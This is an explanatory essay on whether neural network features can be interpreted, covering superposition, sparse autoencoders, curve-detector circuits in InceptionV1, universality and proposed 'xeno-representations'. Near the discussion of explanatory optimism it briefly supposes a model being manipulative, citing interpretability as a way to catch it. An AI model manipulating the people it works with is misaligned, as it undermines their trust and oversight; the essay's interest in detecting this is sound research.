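# Can the features learned by neural networks be interpreted, and do they add up to a worldview?

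## What learned features are and what interpreting them means

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The trained network then sorts its inputs by internal distinctions that no engineer wrote down, such as curved edges versus straight ones, dogs versus cats, and a great many that are harder to name. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Researchers call these distinctions features. Interpretability is the attempt to find out what they are and how a network computes with them, and the people who work on it disagree about whether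 it can succeed even in principle.

A greyscale photograph enters a neural network as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each unit, or neuron, in the first layer multiplies every incoming number by a separate weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed rule to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. A common rule, the rectifier or ReLU, keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. With ReLU, the activation is a = max(0, w · x + b), where x is the input, w the neuron's weights and b its bias. The activations of one layer, written in order, form an activation vector, which is the input to the next layer.

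A neuron that receives only two neighbouring pixels, with a weight of +1 on the left one, −1 on the right one and no bias, is a crude detector of edges that are bright on the left. If the left pixel has brightness 0.9 and the right one 0.2, the activation is 0.7. With the brightnesses swapped, the total is −0.7, which the rectifier turns into 0.

An engineer could have chosen those two weights, and for a long time engineers did design features by hand. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes this older practice. Raw pixels make poor input for a classical classifier, so its designer first computes new quantities from them, based on colour, frequency or edge detectors, and gives the classifier those instead. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, takes the raw pixels. Its weights start out random. Training runs the network on labelled examples, measures the error of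 its outputs, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions, the first layers respond to edges and simple textures, later ones to more complex patterns, and the last convolutional layers to objects and their parts. The designer chose the data, the error measure and the number of layers, but the edge detectors developed during training.

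Most language models use a different design, the transformer, in which each layer adds its result to a running vector instead of replacing it. The vector at any depth is therefore the encoding of the input plus the outputs of all layers so far. In both designs, the feature space at a given place in the network is the set of all possible activation vectors there. Each input is a point in this space, and the distances between points can differ greatly from the distances between the raw inputs. For example, two photographs of the same dog may lie close together even if they have almost no pixels in common.

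### Three meanings of "feature"

Researchers use the word "feature" in several ways. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode. Given the word "dog", a model's activations might encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". This definition is natural, but it rules out features that humans can't interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues object to it for this reason in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They would still want to call a chemical structure a feature if AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, relied on it before chemists understood it.

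Another usage, found in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), treats features as directions in activation space, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. A direction is a list of numbers, one for each neuron, and the feature's strength on a given input is the dot product of that list with the activation vector. A single neuron is the special case with a 1 for that neuron and 0 for all the others. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language software. The vector for "king", minus that for "man", plus that for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. This definition is too broad, though, because even a layer of two neurons has infinitely many directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that "cat" and "car" look like features, whereas "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of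 two. They prefer to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and they admit that this is slightly circular.

A third usage comes from programming. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights of a network to a compiled program that an analyst must reverse engineer without the source code. A feature is then something like a variable, an intermediate result that later steps use. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a feature in nearly the same way, as "a unit of data that is useful for future computations". It notes that some variables describe the input ("apple") while others belong to the middle of the calculation or to the upcoming output ("open mouth"), a distinction that the other usages obscure. A researcher who looks only at which inputs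 activate a feature of the second kind may search for a common property that those inputs do not have.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace part of the confusion about features to mixing up two things that philosophers of mind have long distinguished. A representation has a vehicle, the internal thing that carries information, and a content, the thing in the world that the information is about. The same writers often use "feature" for both vehicles, such as directions, and contents, such as curves or the Golden Gate Bridge. Even with this distinction, people disagree about what the vehicles are. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four candidates in current use (neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and parts of a circuit) and describes a real dispute about the right level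 of analysis.

The difference between these usages matters because they don't always pick out the same things. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on vision transformers that count objects in an image. Such a network keeps a separate activation vector for each patch of the image. The experimenters trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the count from an activation vector. They also used patching, which replaces an activation vector with one from a different run, to see whether the answer changed. In the final layer, the count was still a recognisable property of the patches that contained objects, and probes predicted it accurately, but patching those vectors no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object patches did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

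A direction also need not correspond to a recognisable property. *Learned Features* reports that in one late layer of VGG, an image classifier, 193 of 512 channels (groups of neurons that apply the same weights at every position) matched none of the roughly one thousand labelled concepts in a test collection. That figure depends on the collection and on a fairly lax threshold for a match, so it cannot show that the 193 channels are meaningless or that a person with more labels could not name them.

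A feature is a distinction among inputs that a network represents and uses. This definition is the most useful one for asking whether features can be interpreted, because it leaves open whether a human would recognise what a feature represents, which has to be investigated. The idea that networks encode features as directions is a hypothesis. It is well supported for many features, but Barez and colleagues also cite substantial evidence of representations that no single direction captures.

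### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The obvious way to look for features is to examine neurons one at a time. This sometimes works, but often a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that seem unrelated to people. For example, Olah and colleagues found that neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle quality that the three might share and concluded that there was none, because images made to activate the neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets side by side. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for twenty-five possible connections.

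One explanation, which researchers still dispute for large models, is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles can be slightly off, the number of available directions grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, since a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps it. Interference is low when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Most features of the world are sparse. For example, few sentences mention Martin Luther King.

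Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the networks gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the networks represented four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

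The smallest instructive case has three features in a plane, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through it. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 and set the arrows 120 degrees apart:

- w₁ = (1, 0)
- w₂ = (−½, √3/2)
- w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any arrow with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is −½. The activation vector is the sum of the active features' arrows, each multiplied by that feature's strength. A feature is read back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's arrow, then applying the rectifier.

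| Active features (strength 1) | Activation vector | Readouts for features 1, 2, 3 | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, all the interference is negative and the rectifier sets it to zero, so two dimensions can represent three features without error. When two features are active at strength 1, the rectifier still removes the false reading on feature 3, but the two active features interfere with each other, and each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If their strengths differ, the weaker one can be lost. For example, if feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.4, feature 2 reads 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the rectifier sets to zero. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel, and the vector is the same as for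 an input with no active features.

The last two failures differ in whether the information survives. When all three features are equally active, it is lost, and no readout can recover it. When two are active, the activation vector still determines both strengths exactly, provided one knows that at most two features are present, but the simple readout gets them wrong. Whether a feature counts as present therefore depends partly on the method used to read it. Shi and colleagues give a smaller example, in which two on-or-off features lie on a single line and point in opposite directions. Readouts with a rectifier recover both almost perfectly as the features become rare, but a purely linear readout never explains more than half of the variation in either. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise notes that a property may still be present when a linear probe fails to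 find it.

Sparsity makes this trade-off worthwhile. Suppose each of the three features is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others. Then about 99 in 100 of the inputs that activate any of them activate exactly one, and for those inputs the readout is exact.

### Recovering the directions

In the plane the three arrows were given. In a trained network nobody knows them, or how many there are, and the researcher has only a large collection of activation vectors. The usual tool for the job is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. It has two parts. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z, one for each dictionary entry, and a decoder multiplies each entry by its number and adds up the results. Training minimises, on average over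 many inputs, the quantity

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D(z) is the decoder's reconstruction. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. As Barez and colleagues explain, the entries usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise training could shrink the numbers and stretch the entries to match, and the penalty would fall with no gain in sparsity.

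In the plane example, the procedure receives a cloud of points, most of which lie on three rays from the centre. A dictionary of horizontal and vertical directions could reconstruct all of them but would need two numbers for each point on two of the rays. A dictionary with one entry along each ray needs only one number per point, so its penalty is lower, and its entries are the original arrows. This works because the features in the example are directions, are sparse and combine by addition, which are all assumptions in a large network.

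### What counts as interpreting a feature

Interpreting a feature can mean two things. The first, which we can call identification, is locating the feature and measuring which inputs activate it and how the output changes when an experimenter suppresses or amplifies it. The second is stating in human terms what the feature stands for, which fits the word "interpretation" better.

Identifying a learned feature is harder than finding a direction that correlates with something. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a test on language models that answered true or false. The experimenters broke the activations into the entries of a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the entries by how heavily a probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Removing entries that ranked high on both flipped the model's answers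 far more often than removing the same number that only the probe relied on. Much of the information the probe found about the answer therefore played little part in producing it.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. At the lowest level, some decoder predicts the feature better with the activations than without them. At a higher level, intervening on the feature changes behaviour in the expected way. At the highest, an explanation in terms of features predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. None of the six levels requires a word for the feature, so a researcher could in principle meet them all without being able to say what the feature is about. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and give a good label to a direction that the network does not use.

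So "possible in principle" covers several questions, and a person can answer yes to one and no to the next.

1. Does a network have definite units? Olah and colleagues say it does: features are the fundamental units, weights join them into circuits, and similar ones form in different networks. If instead many ways of cutting up the same activations serve equally well, there is no fact about which features the network has, only about which description suits a purpose.
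2. Can instruments find out what each unit does? Definite units would be of little help if every available method confused what a network uses with what merely accompanies it.
3. Can anyone state the content of a unit in human terms? *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as units that do not break down into simpler independent factors, and expects that some of them will match no human concept.
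4. Can a person grasp the whole? InceptionV1 is tiny beside a current language model, and according to *Learned Features* nine of its convolutional layers already contain more than 5,000 channels. A complete set of accurate labels might still leave the reader with no understanding of the network, much as a dictionary does not teach anyone a language.

A fifth question is whether the feature space as a whole amounts to a worldview, and it would remain open even if the answer to the other four were yes. A feature space places some things near each other and others far apart. Suppose photographs of wolves lie close to photographs of snow because most wolves in the training pictures stood in snow. That nearness affects how the network classifies a husky in winter. It may be only an accident of the photographs, or it may belong to a general way of ordering things that is coherent enough to be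 called a worldview.

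## The case that features are discovered rather than designed

Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team before he helped to found the AI company Anthropic, holds that networks have definite units and that people can understand them. His case starts from *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
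2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This is the claim of universality.

Olah and colleagues called all three claims "deliberately speculative". They modeled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong position was worth stating clearly even at the risk of being wrong. They also meant their claims partly as advice about how to look at a network.

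The essay compares interpretability with cell biology throughout. Microscopes gave biologists a new object to study, the cell, as well as making zoology more precise. Olah and colleagues suspected that studying single neurons and weights closely might do the same for neural networks, which most interpretability researchers were then trying to explain as wholes. They also used the comparison to answer the charge that such work is too qualitative to be science. By their account, the microscope was neglected for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published his drawings in *Micrographia*, and the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result.

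An analogy can't show that networks contain anything like cells. But claims about a small circuit are falsifiable, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Olah and colleagues wanted interpretability to be judged as a natural science, by testing such predictions, more than by benchmarks or by whether users find an explanation helpful.

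### Ten neurons that detect curves

In 2020, many researchers doubted that neurons beyond the first layers detect anything recognisable. Some sceptics thought networks rely mostly on texture, so an apparent dog detector might only detect fur. Curves were a good test case because they are easy to draw and only a modest step beyond edges, which nearly everyone accepted that networks detect. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, spent months studying ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds most to curves at one orientation. Training had rewarded the network only for sorting photographs into categories, many of them dog breeds, and not for finding curves.

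Cammarata and colleagues break the statement that a neuron detects curves into several claims. Curves themselves must activate the neuron, rather than something that tends to accompany them. The neuron must respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and it must have no other function. Together, the ten neurons they studied must also cover every orientation.

They began with feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to maximise a neuron's activation. The result was a curve every time, even when they rewarded the program for producing images that differed from one another. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, which is evidence that curves themselves activate the neuron, rather than something that merely tends to appear with them. The consistent results also make it less likely that the neuron responds about equally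 to two unrelated things, as the cat-and-car neuron does. Researchers dispute how much these images prove, and the images show only what activates the neuron most strongly. It could respond to something else entirely at ordinary levels of activation.

Cammarata and colleagues sampled photographs across the full activation range of one neuron, 3b:379, to check what it responds to at ordinary activation levels. The neuron is active on about 11 per cent of inputs. Its strongest activations came from clear curves at the right orientation, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Before the rectifier, values near zero came mostly from straight lines, and the most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away.

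However, many of the strongest examples were pictures of clocks, and a clock detector would have produced the same collection. To check what the neuron was responding to, Cammarata and colleagues looked at how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to its input. Each contribution is the earlier neuron's activation times its weight. They turned these contributions back into pictures and found that the curved lines in the photographs accounted for the activation.

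Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, as curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong orientation, or images with no curve. His labels matched strong activations well but matched weak ones, which are far more common, much less well. To account for both, the team multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs, so that an activation of 500 on one input in a thousand counts as much as an activation of 10 on fifty in a thousand. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the neuron's output. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves he had missed, and the pictures of contributions did show some faint curves. That explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the label is wrong when the label and the activation disagree. Of the four claims, the claim that the neuron responds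 only to curves has the weakest support from photographs.

When the team rotated photographs that activated one of the ten neurons, that neuron's activation faded and the next one's rose, and so on around the circle. This is what one would expect if the ten neurons detect the same thing at different orientations, and it would be a strange coincidence otherwise. The team also drew artificial curves, without clocks, wheels or other natural context. Some of these drawings activated a neuron 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and changing their colour and brightness made little difference. Since the neurons respond to curves of many radii, and weakly even to straight edges, they might have been responding to any line at the right angle. To test this, the team drew sharp corners and gradually rounded them off. The neurons responded more strongly as the corners became rounder.

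In the same drawings, however, barely visible changes in a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is therefore a good description of what these neurons usually do, but not an exact rule.

The evidence so far comes from studying the neuron from outside, as a neuroscientist studies a cell in an animal's brain, but in an artificial network one can also read the weights. A simpler curve detector in an earlier layer connects to one of the ten through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that where the two orientations match, the large positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron adds up short pieces of curve along an arc. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at those points. Nothing in the large weights suggested that anything else activates the neuron, though many small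 weights remained unexplained. The curve detectors in turn feed into neurons that detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces, which suggests that the network uses the information about curves, whereas a probe can find information that the network doesn't use.

In the most demanding test, described in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following the algorithm they believed they had found, and measured its responses to drawn curves. Its neurons responded much like InceptionV1's trained neurons across a range of radii and orientations. The test shows that their explanation is precise enough to reproduce this behaviour approximately. A verbal explanation can fit every observation and still be too vague for that. The test does not prove that InceptionV1 works the same way in every detail, because different circuits can give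 the same responses. The evidence for that comes from reading the original weights. Olah added in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that one can splice handwritten weights into the original network in place of the part they imitate.

Together, the tests make a strong case that curves activate these neurons and that the network uses their output. Curves are an easy case, though, because people already have a word for them and can draw them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines a harder case, neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth areas on the other. These neurons puzzled Olah and colleagues at first. The likely explanation is that this contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Nobody had predicted these neurons, but the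 idea was simple once someone had it, and the tests for curves worked on them with small changes.

Circuits in later layers are more elaborate. Over several layers, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways. The pathways inhibit each other, and a later neuron combines them to respond to a head facing either way. The network could have relied on fur, eyes and a snout in any arrangement, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced such an orderly circuit.

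### Weights as a program

In his 2022 note on interpretable bases, Olah asks why one should look for features at all, and starts from the number of possible inputs. A picture of only 100 pixels, each black or white, can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. Nobody can understand a network by going through what it does with each input, but programmers do understand software that accepts just as many inputs, because the code is a finite description of what happens to all of them. The weights of a network are a finite description too. Olah compares them to a compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the computer's memory.

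A person can't understand a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, the meaning of a weight depends on the meanings of the two activations it connects. But an activation vector may have thousands of dimensions, so the original difficulty of having too many possibilities to study returns inside the network. Olah again borrows the programmer's solution, which is to divide the memory into variables that one can understand separately. If a layer held 100 features, each either present or absent, an analyst could learn 100 meanings instead of studying 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. He therefore considers the search for an interpretable basis, a set of directions that each make sense alone, arguably the central task.

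Single neurons would be the most convenient basis for interpreting features. Olah argues that we might expect features to line up with neurons because the rectifier acts on each neuron separately, much as a processor acts on whole bytes. Polysemantic neurons seemed to undermine this expectation. However, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field, himself included, misread the classic evidence for superposition. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also defends neurons as interpretable units in language models.

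The argument shows that reverse engineering needs parts that make sense separately, but it leaves open whether networks have such parts. The comparison with software makes this gap easy to miss. Someone analyzing a compiled program knows there are variables to recover because a programmer declared them in the source code, whereas a trained network never had source code.

Olah's other comparison, with living things, avoids that problem. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he described the architecture as a scaffold on which circuits grow, and the training objective as the light they grow towards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Olah likes to say AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares their makers to gardeners, who choose the species, the water and the trellis but not the exact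 shape of the plant.

If nobody designed the mechanism inside a network, researchers should not assume in advance what it contains. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes a researcher who looks for a dog-head detector one layer too early. That layer has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe can combine them to predict dog heads very accurately, so the researcher will report a dog-head feature that the layer does not have. Olah therefore recommends working upwards from neurons and weights. He hopes that small, well-understood circuits can serve as a foundation for checking larger claims. However, he told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit his field had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights. The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions.

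### Three meanings of "discovered"

The claim that features are discovered could mean that no programmer wrote them, that they exist before any researcher looks for them, or that anything that learns about the world must learn them because of how the world is structured. Olah moves between these meanings in his arguments, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

No programmer wrote the curve detectors. The high-low frequency detectors are an even clearer case, since nobody had thought of them beforehand. But engineers' choices still affect the features a network learns. Engineers often shift the colours of training pictures at random to make a network more robust, and Olah told 80,000 Hours that he can often tell how strongly they did so from the network's feature visualisations.

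Whether features exist before anyone looks is a harder question. The weights and activations certainly do, but how they are divided into features might depend on the researcher. This worry is small for the curve detectors, because the neurons are parts of the network itself, later neurons use them as curve detectors, and several independent tests give consistent results about what they do.

The next layer is already less clear. One neuron there, 4a:406, can be described as a detector of upward-facing curves with odd secondary responses. Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, because it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. They offer it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. The neuron responds the same way under either description, so the judgement is about what it represents.

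When features do not correspond to individual neurons, the researcher's choices matter more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. They believe that networks contain real structure that explanations can match, but stress that every method relies on a theory. For example, a sparse autoencoder would return a list of sparse, additive features whether or not the network is structured that way, so the form of the list is not evidence that it is correct.

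The strongest version of this claim is that any good learner must learn certain features because of how the world is structured. In what he called "wild speculation", Olah said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "dog" may be a natural category in the universe and not just a quirk of human thought, and that using the idea of a line is in some sense the simplest way to understand a room. If so, systems that look for simple descriptions would arrive at the same features.

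The evidence that features are discovered rather than designed is that the same ones recur in different networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks with different architectures, and some of the same low-level features in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. They acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal, and systematic tests came later. They also recognized that two features can be highly correlated without being the same, as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies might be.

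Features may also recur for the more ordinary reason that the networks have similar designs and were trained on similar photographs. Olah gives an example from his work with colleagues on CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. They found a neuron dedicated to Donald Trump in every network they looked at. It responded to pictures of his face and to his written name. Trump was a very prominent topic when people were making the pictures and captions, and that is enough to explain the neuron, even though he is not a natural category.

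Evidence from animals is harder to explain in this way, because animals don't learn from captioned photographs. In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if artificial networks predicted a feature that biologists then found in brains, and suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Olah later told the podcast that follow-up research had found them in rats or mice. Curve detectors also occur in monkeys. For simple visual features, then, there is a fair case that the way light and objects behave pushes very different learners towards the same solutions. Extending that case to dog detectors would be a large step, and extending it to the features of language models would be a larger one, because those models learn from text that people wrote.

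### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Even features that were discovered in all three senses might be beyond human understanding, since many things in nature are hard for us to grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability research therefore rests on a further premise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi picture two sets of concepts, those that a machine can use and those that a human can understand. Some machine concepts may be outside the human set only until someone learns them, with effort and a good explanation. Others, which they call alien concepts, may be impossible to translate. The strong form of their principle is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that the intelligence contains explanatory knowledge and falls within a certain class of complexity. The weak form replaces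 "everything" with "most". Both forms allow the human plenty of time, external memory and other tools.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability needs the principle because an explanation must do more than predict the network's outputs. Each of its steps should also match what the network computes at the corresponding stage, a requirement they call explanatory faithfulness. If most of the concepts the network relies on were alien, a faithful explanation would have to use them, and no human could follow it. Leaving those concepts out would make the explanation unfaithful, so the project would fail either way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument that the principle is true. They show only what would follow if it were false, and they invite others to prove or refute it.

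The argument works against the ambition of understanding a whole network, but has less force against more modest aims. The work on curve detectors would still be valid even if later layers were full of alien concepts. Olah told 80,000 Hours about similar fallback aims, such as understanding only whether a model is being manipulative at a given moment, or catching some of its problems some of the time. These require a few important concepts to be understandable, but perhaps not most.

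The principle is also hard to test as it stands, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the class of complexity for others to define. If the class contained only systems that humans can understand, the principle would be true by definition. They hope for something like the theory of computation, where any universal computer can simulate any other, so that any mind above some threshold could understand the explanations of any other mind in its class. But people can simulate a system without understanding it. A person with enough time and paper could carry out every multiplication in InceptionV1 and reach the right label without knowing why it was right.

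Support for the principle is limited to researchers' experience. Olah and colleagues report that, after thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they believe the typical one is understandable, and that neurons which seemed mysterious usually turned out to have a simple explanation. They spent most of those hours on a network of about 10,000 neurons that sorts photographs of everyday things. People are already expert at that task, so they were more likely to recognise this network's features than those of a network trained on something humans do badly or not at all.

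## The case that some learned features match no human concept

Olah and colleagues' optimism is based on neurons that people eventually understood. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suspect that large language models also contain features that researchers could locate, measure and manipulate, but whose meaning nobody could state. They call these xeno-representations, after the Greek word for a stranger. They report no confirmed example, but they offer a mathematical argument, an argument about how researchers look for features, and a plan for a search.

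The claim that some learned features match no human concept is stronger than the common remark that AI is an alien intelligence. A model might outdo every human at a familiar task, pursue a goal that its makers did not want but can describe, or propose an idea that nobody would have had but that is clear once stated. None of this requires a concept that people lack. People can also understand something they have never encountered by combining concepts they already have, as anyone who knows what women and fish are can understand what a mermaid would be.

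One of their hypothetical examples is a feature that activates on a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music (the harmony prepares one final chord and another arrives), an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. "Overturned expectation" roughly covers all of these, but the model might group them by something more exact, for which people have no word or concept.

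### Identification without interpretation

Pierucci and colleagues put the claim in terms of sets. Let M contain all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and let H be the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. The remainder is X, the xeno-representations:

X = M \ H, so M = H ∪ X, and H and X have no members in common.

Human concepts that the model lacks are outside all three sets. The notation is only bookkeeping, since X could be empty.

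Pierucci and colleagues propose identifying a model's internal structures before interpreting them. Researchers would look for a structure that recurs across many prompts, without deciding beforehand what it should mean. They would then alter it and compare the change in output with the changes caused by equally large alterations in random directions, which show how much of the effect is mere disruption. Only then would they try to interpret the structure. If it is stable and has specific effects, but every attempt to label it gives a weak or shifting answer, it is a candidate for a feature that matches no human concept. Researchers might know, for example, which proofs and pieces of music activate it, which other features lie near it, and how it affects the model's choice of words, but still not know what it represents.

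This procedure is sensible, but its last step is weak because a failure to find a label can have ordinary causes, such as too few examples, a direction that mixes two features, or nobody having had the right idea yet. For example, the high-low frequency detectors would have counted as xeno-representations until someone connected them to blurred backgrounds.

Pierucci and colleagues say they don't want to declare anything permanently unknowable, which is fair, but this leaves X poorly defined. Their first imagined example is a feature that makes distant words more likely to share some quirk of spelling. They note that people could describe this feature completely, so it seems to belong in H. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separated concepts that people have not learned yet from concepts that they cannot learn, and X as defined contains both. Networks plausibly use distinctions for which nobody has a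 concept yet, but it is a much bolder claim that some of these will stay out of reach whatever people do. The two main arguments for xeno-representations need checking against both claims.

### The cardinality argument

The mathematical argument compares the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions.

1. At a given place in a network, let Z be the set of all possible activation vectors. A property of the network's state is a subset of Z, namely the states that have the property. "The refusal direction exceeds a threshold" picks out one such subset.
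2. A scientific description, whether in words, formulas or code, is a finite string of symbols. All finite strings can be put in one numbered list, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. The properties that have a finite description are therefore countable, meaning that they fit on such a list too.
3. Treat Z as infinite. Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every subset of an infinite set. Given any list of subsets P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, take a different state zₙ for each one and form the set that contains zₙ exactly when Pₙ does not. This set differs from every entry on the list.
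4. So some properties of the network's state have no finite description.

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't apply to the features of any actual network. A trained network has finitely many weights, each stored to a fixed number of digits, so they can all be written out as one finite string. A readout rule, such as "take the dot product with this direction and check whether it exceeds 3", is another finite string. Together, the two strings specify exactly which inputs and states have the property that the rule detects. Every property that a trained network computes is therefore on the countable list, and the indescribable ones are subsets of Z that no network uses. A mercury thermometer also has infinitely many possible readings, if one treats height as continuous, and so has uncountably many indescribable sets of readings, but nobody concludes from this that thermometers contain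 distinctions alien to humans.

The argument also fits poorly with the rest of the proposal. Pierucci and colleagues count a feature as identified only when researchers can specify how to locate it, and that specification is a finite description. The argument from Cantor's theorem concerns features that have no finite description, so their own search could not find one.

They concede that most subsets are arbitrary cuts through activation space, accidental correlations or noise, and that the relation between a model's actual features and the describable properties "remains a question about the trained system". They also point out that real activations have finite precision, so Z has some finite number N of states and 2ᴺ properties. A person could in principle describe any of these properties by listing its member states, so the remaining difficulty is the length of the descriptions.

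This gap is enormous. Two neurons with 256 possible activations each have 65,536 joint states. Most properties of those states need a description of roughly 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes, because there are too few shorter strings to give each property its own. With a hundred such neurons, most properties would need about 2⁸⁰⁰ bits, more than any physical object could store. But the properties a network computes are again exceptions. If the network has a million 16-bit weights, any of these properties can be described in two megabytes plus a short program and a readout rule.

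No one can understand two megabytes of weights as a description, so it remains an open question whether a feature also has a description that a person can follow. Counting can't answer that, and neither can the universal approximation theorems that Pierucci and colleagues cite, which show that a large enough network can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded region. Pierucci and colleagues are right that nothing in the architecture confines a network to human concepts. But the theorems cover only what networks could compute. Training determines which of those functions a network learns, and Pierucci and colleagues expect training on human writing to produce a large overlap with human categories.

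### What the methods were built to find

If X has members, the familiarity of the features researchers keep reporting, such as dogs, refusal and the Golden Gate Bridge, needs explaining. Pierucci and colleagues call this a "Fermi paradox of distributional semantics", after Enrico Fermi's question of why nobody has seen aliens in so large a universe. They attribute it to the methods researchers use. A probe needs labelled examples, so a researcher can only train one for a property that someone has already named. Other methods start from a contrast the researcher chose or a trait the researcher described in words. Researchers usually judge even the methods that need no labels by whether people can put sensible labels on the results. The published features are therefore a sample taken with tools made for finding H, and their familiarity is weak evidence about the rest of M.

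Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, examines several of these tools more closely. He uses an old distinction between a concept's extension, which is the collection of things it applies to, and its meaning, which includes what follows from it (a cat is an animal, usually with fur and four legs). The tools all work with only some examples from a concept's extension, and a set of examples never fixes one meaning.

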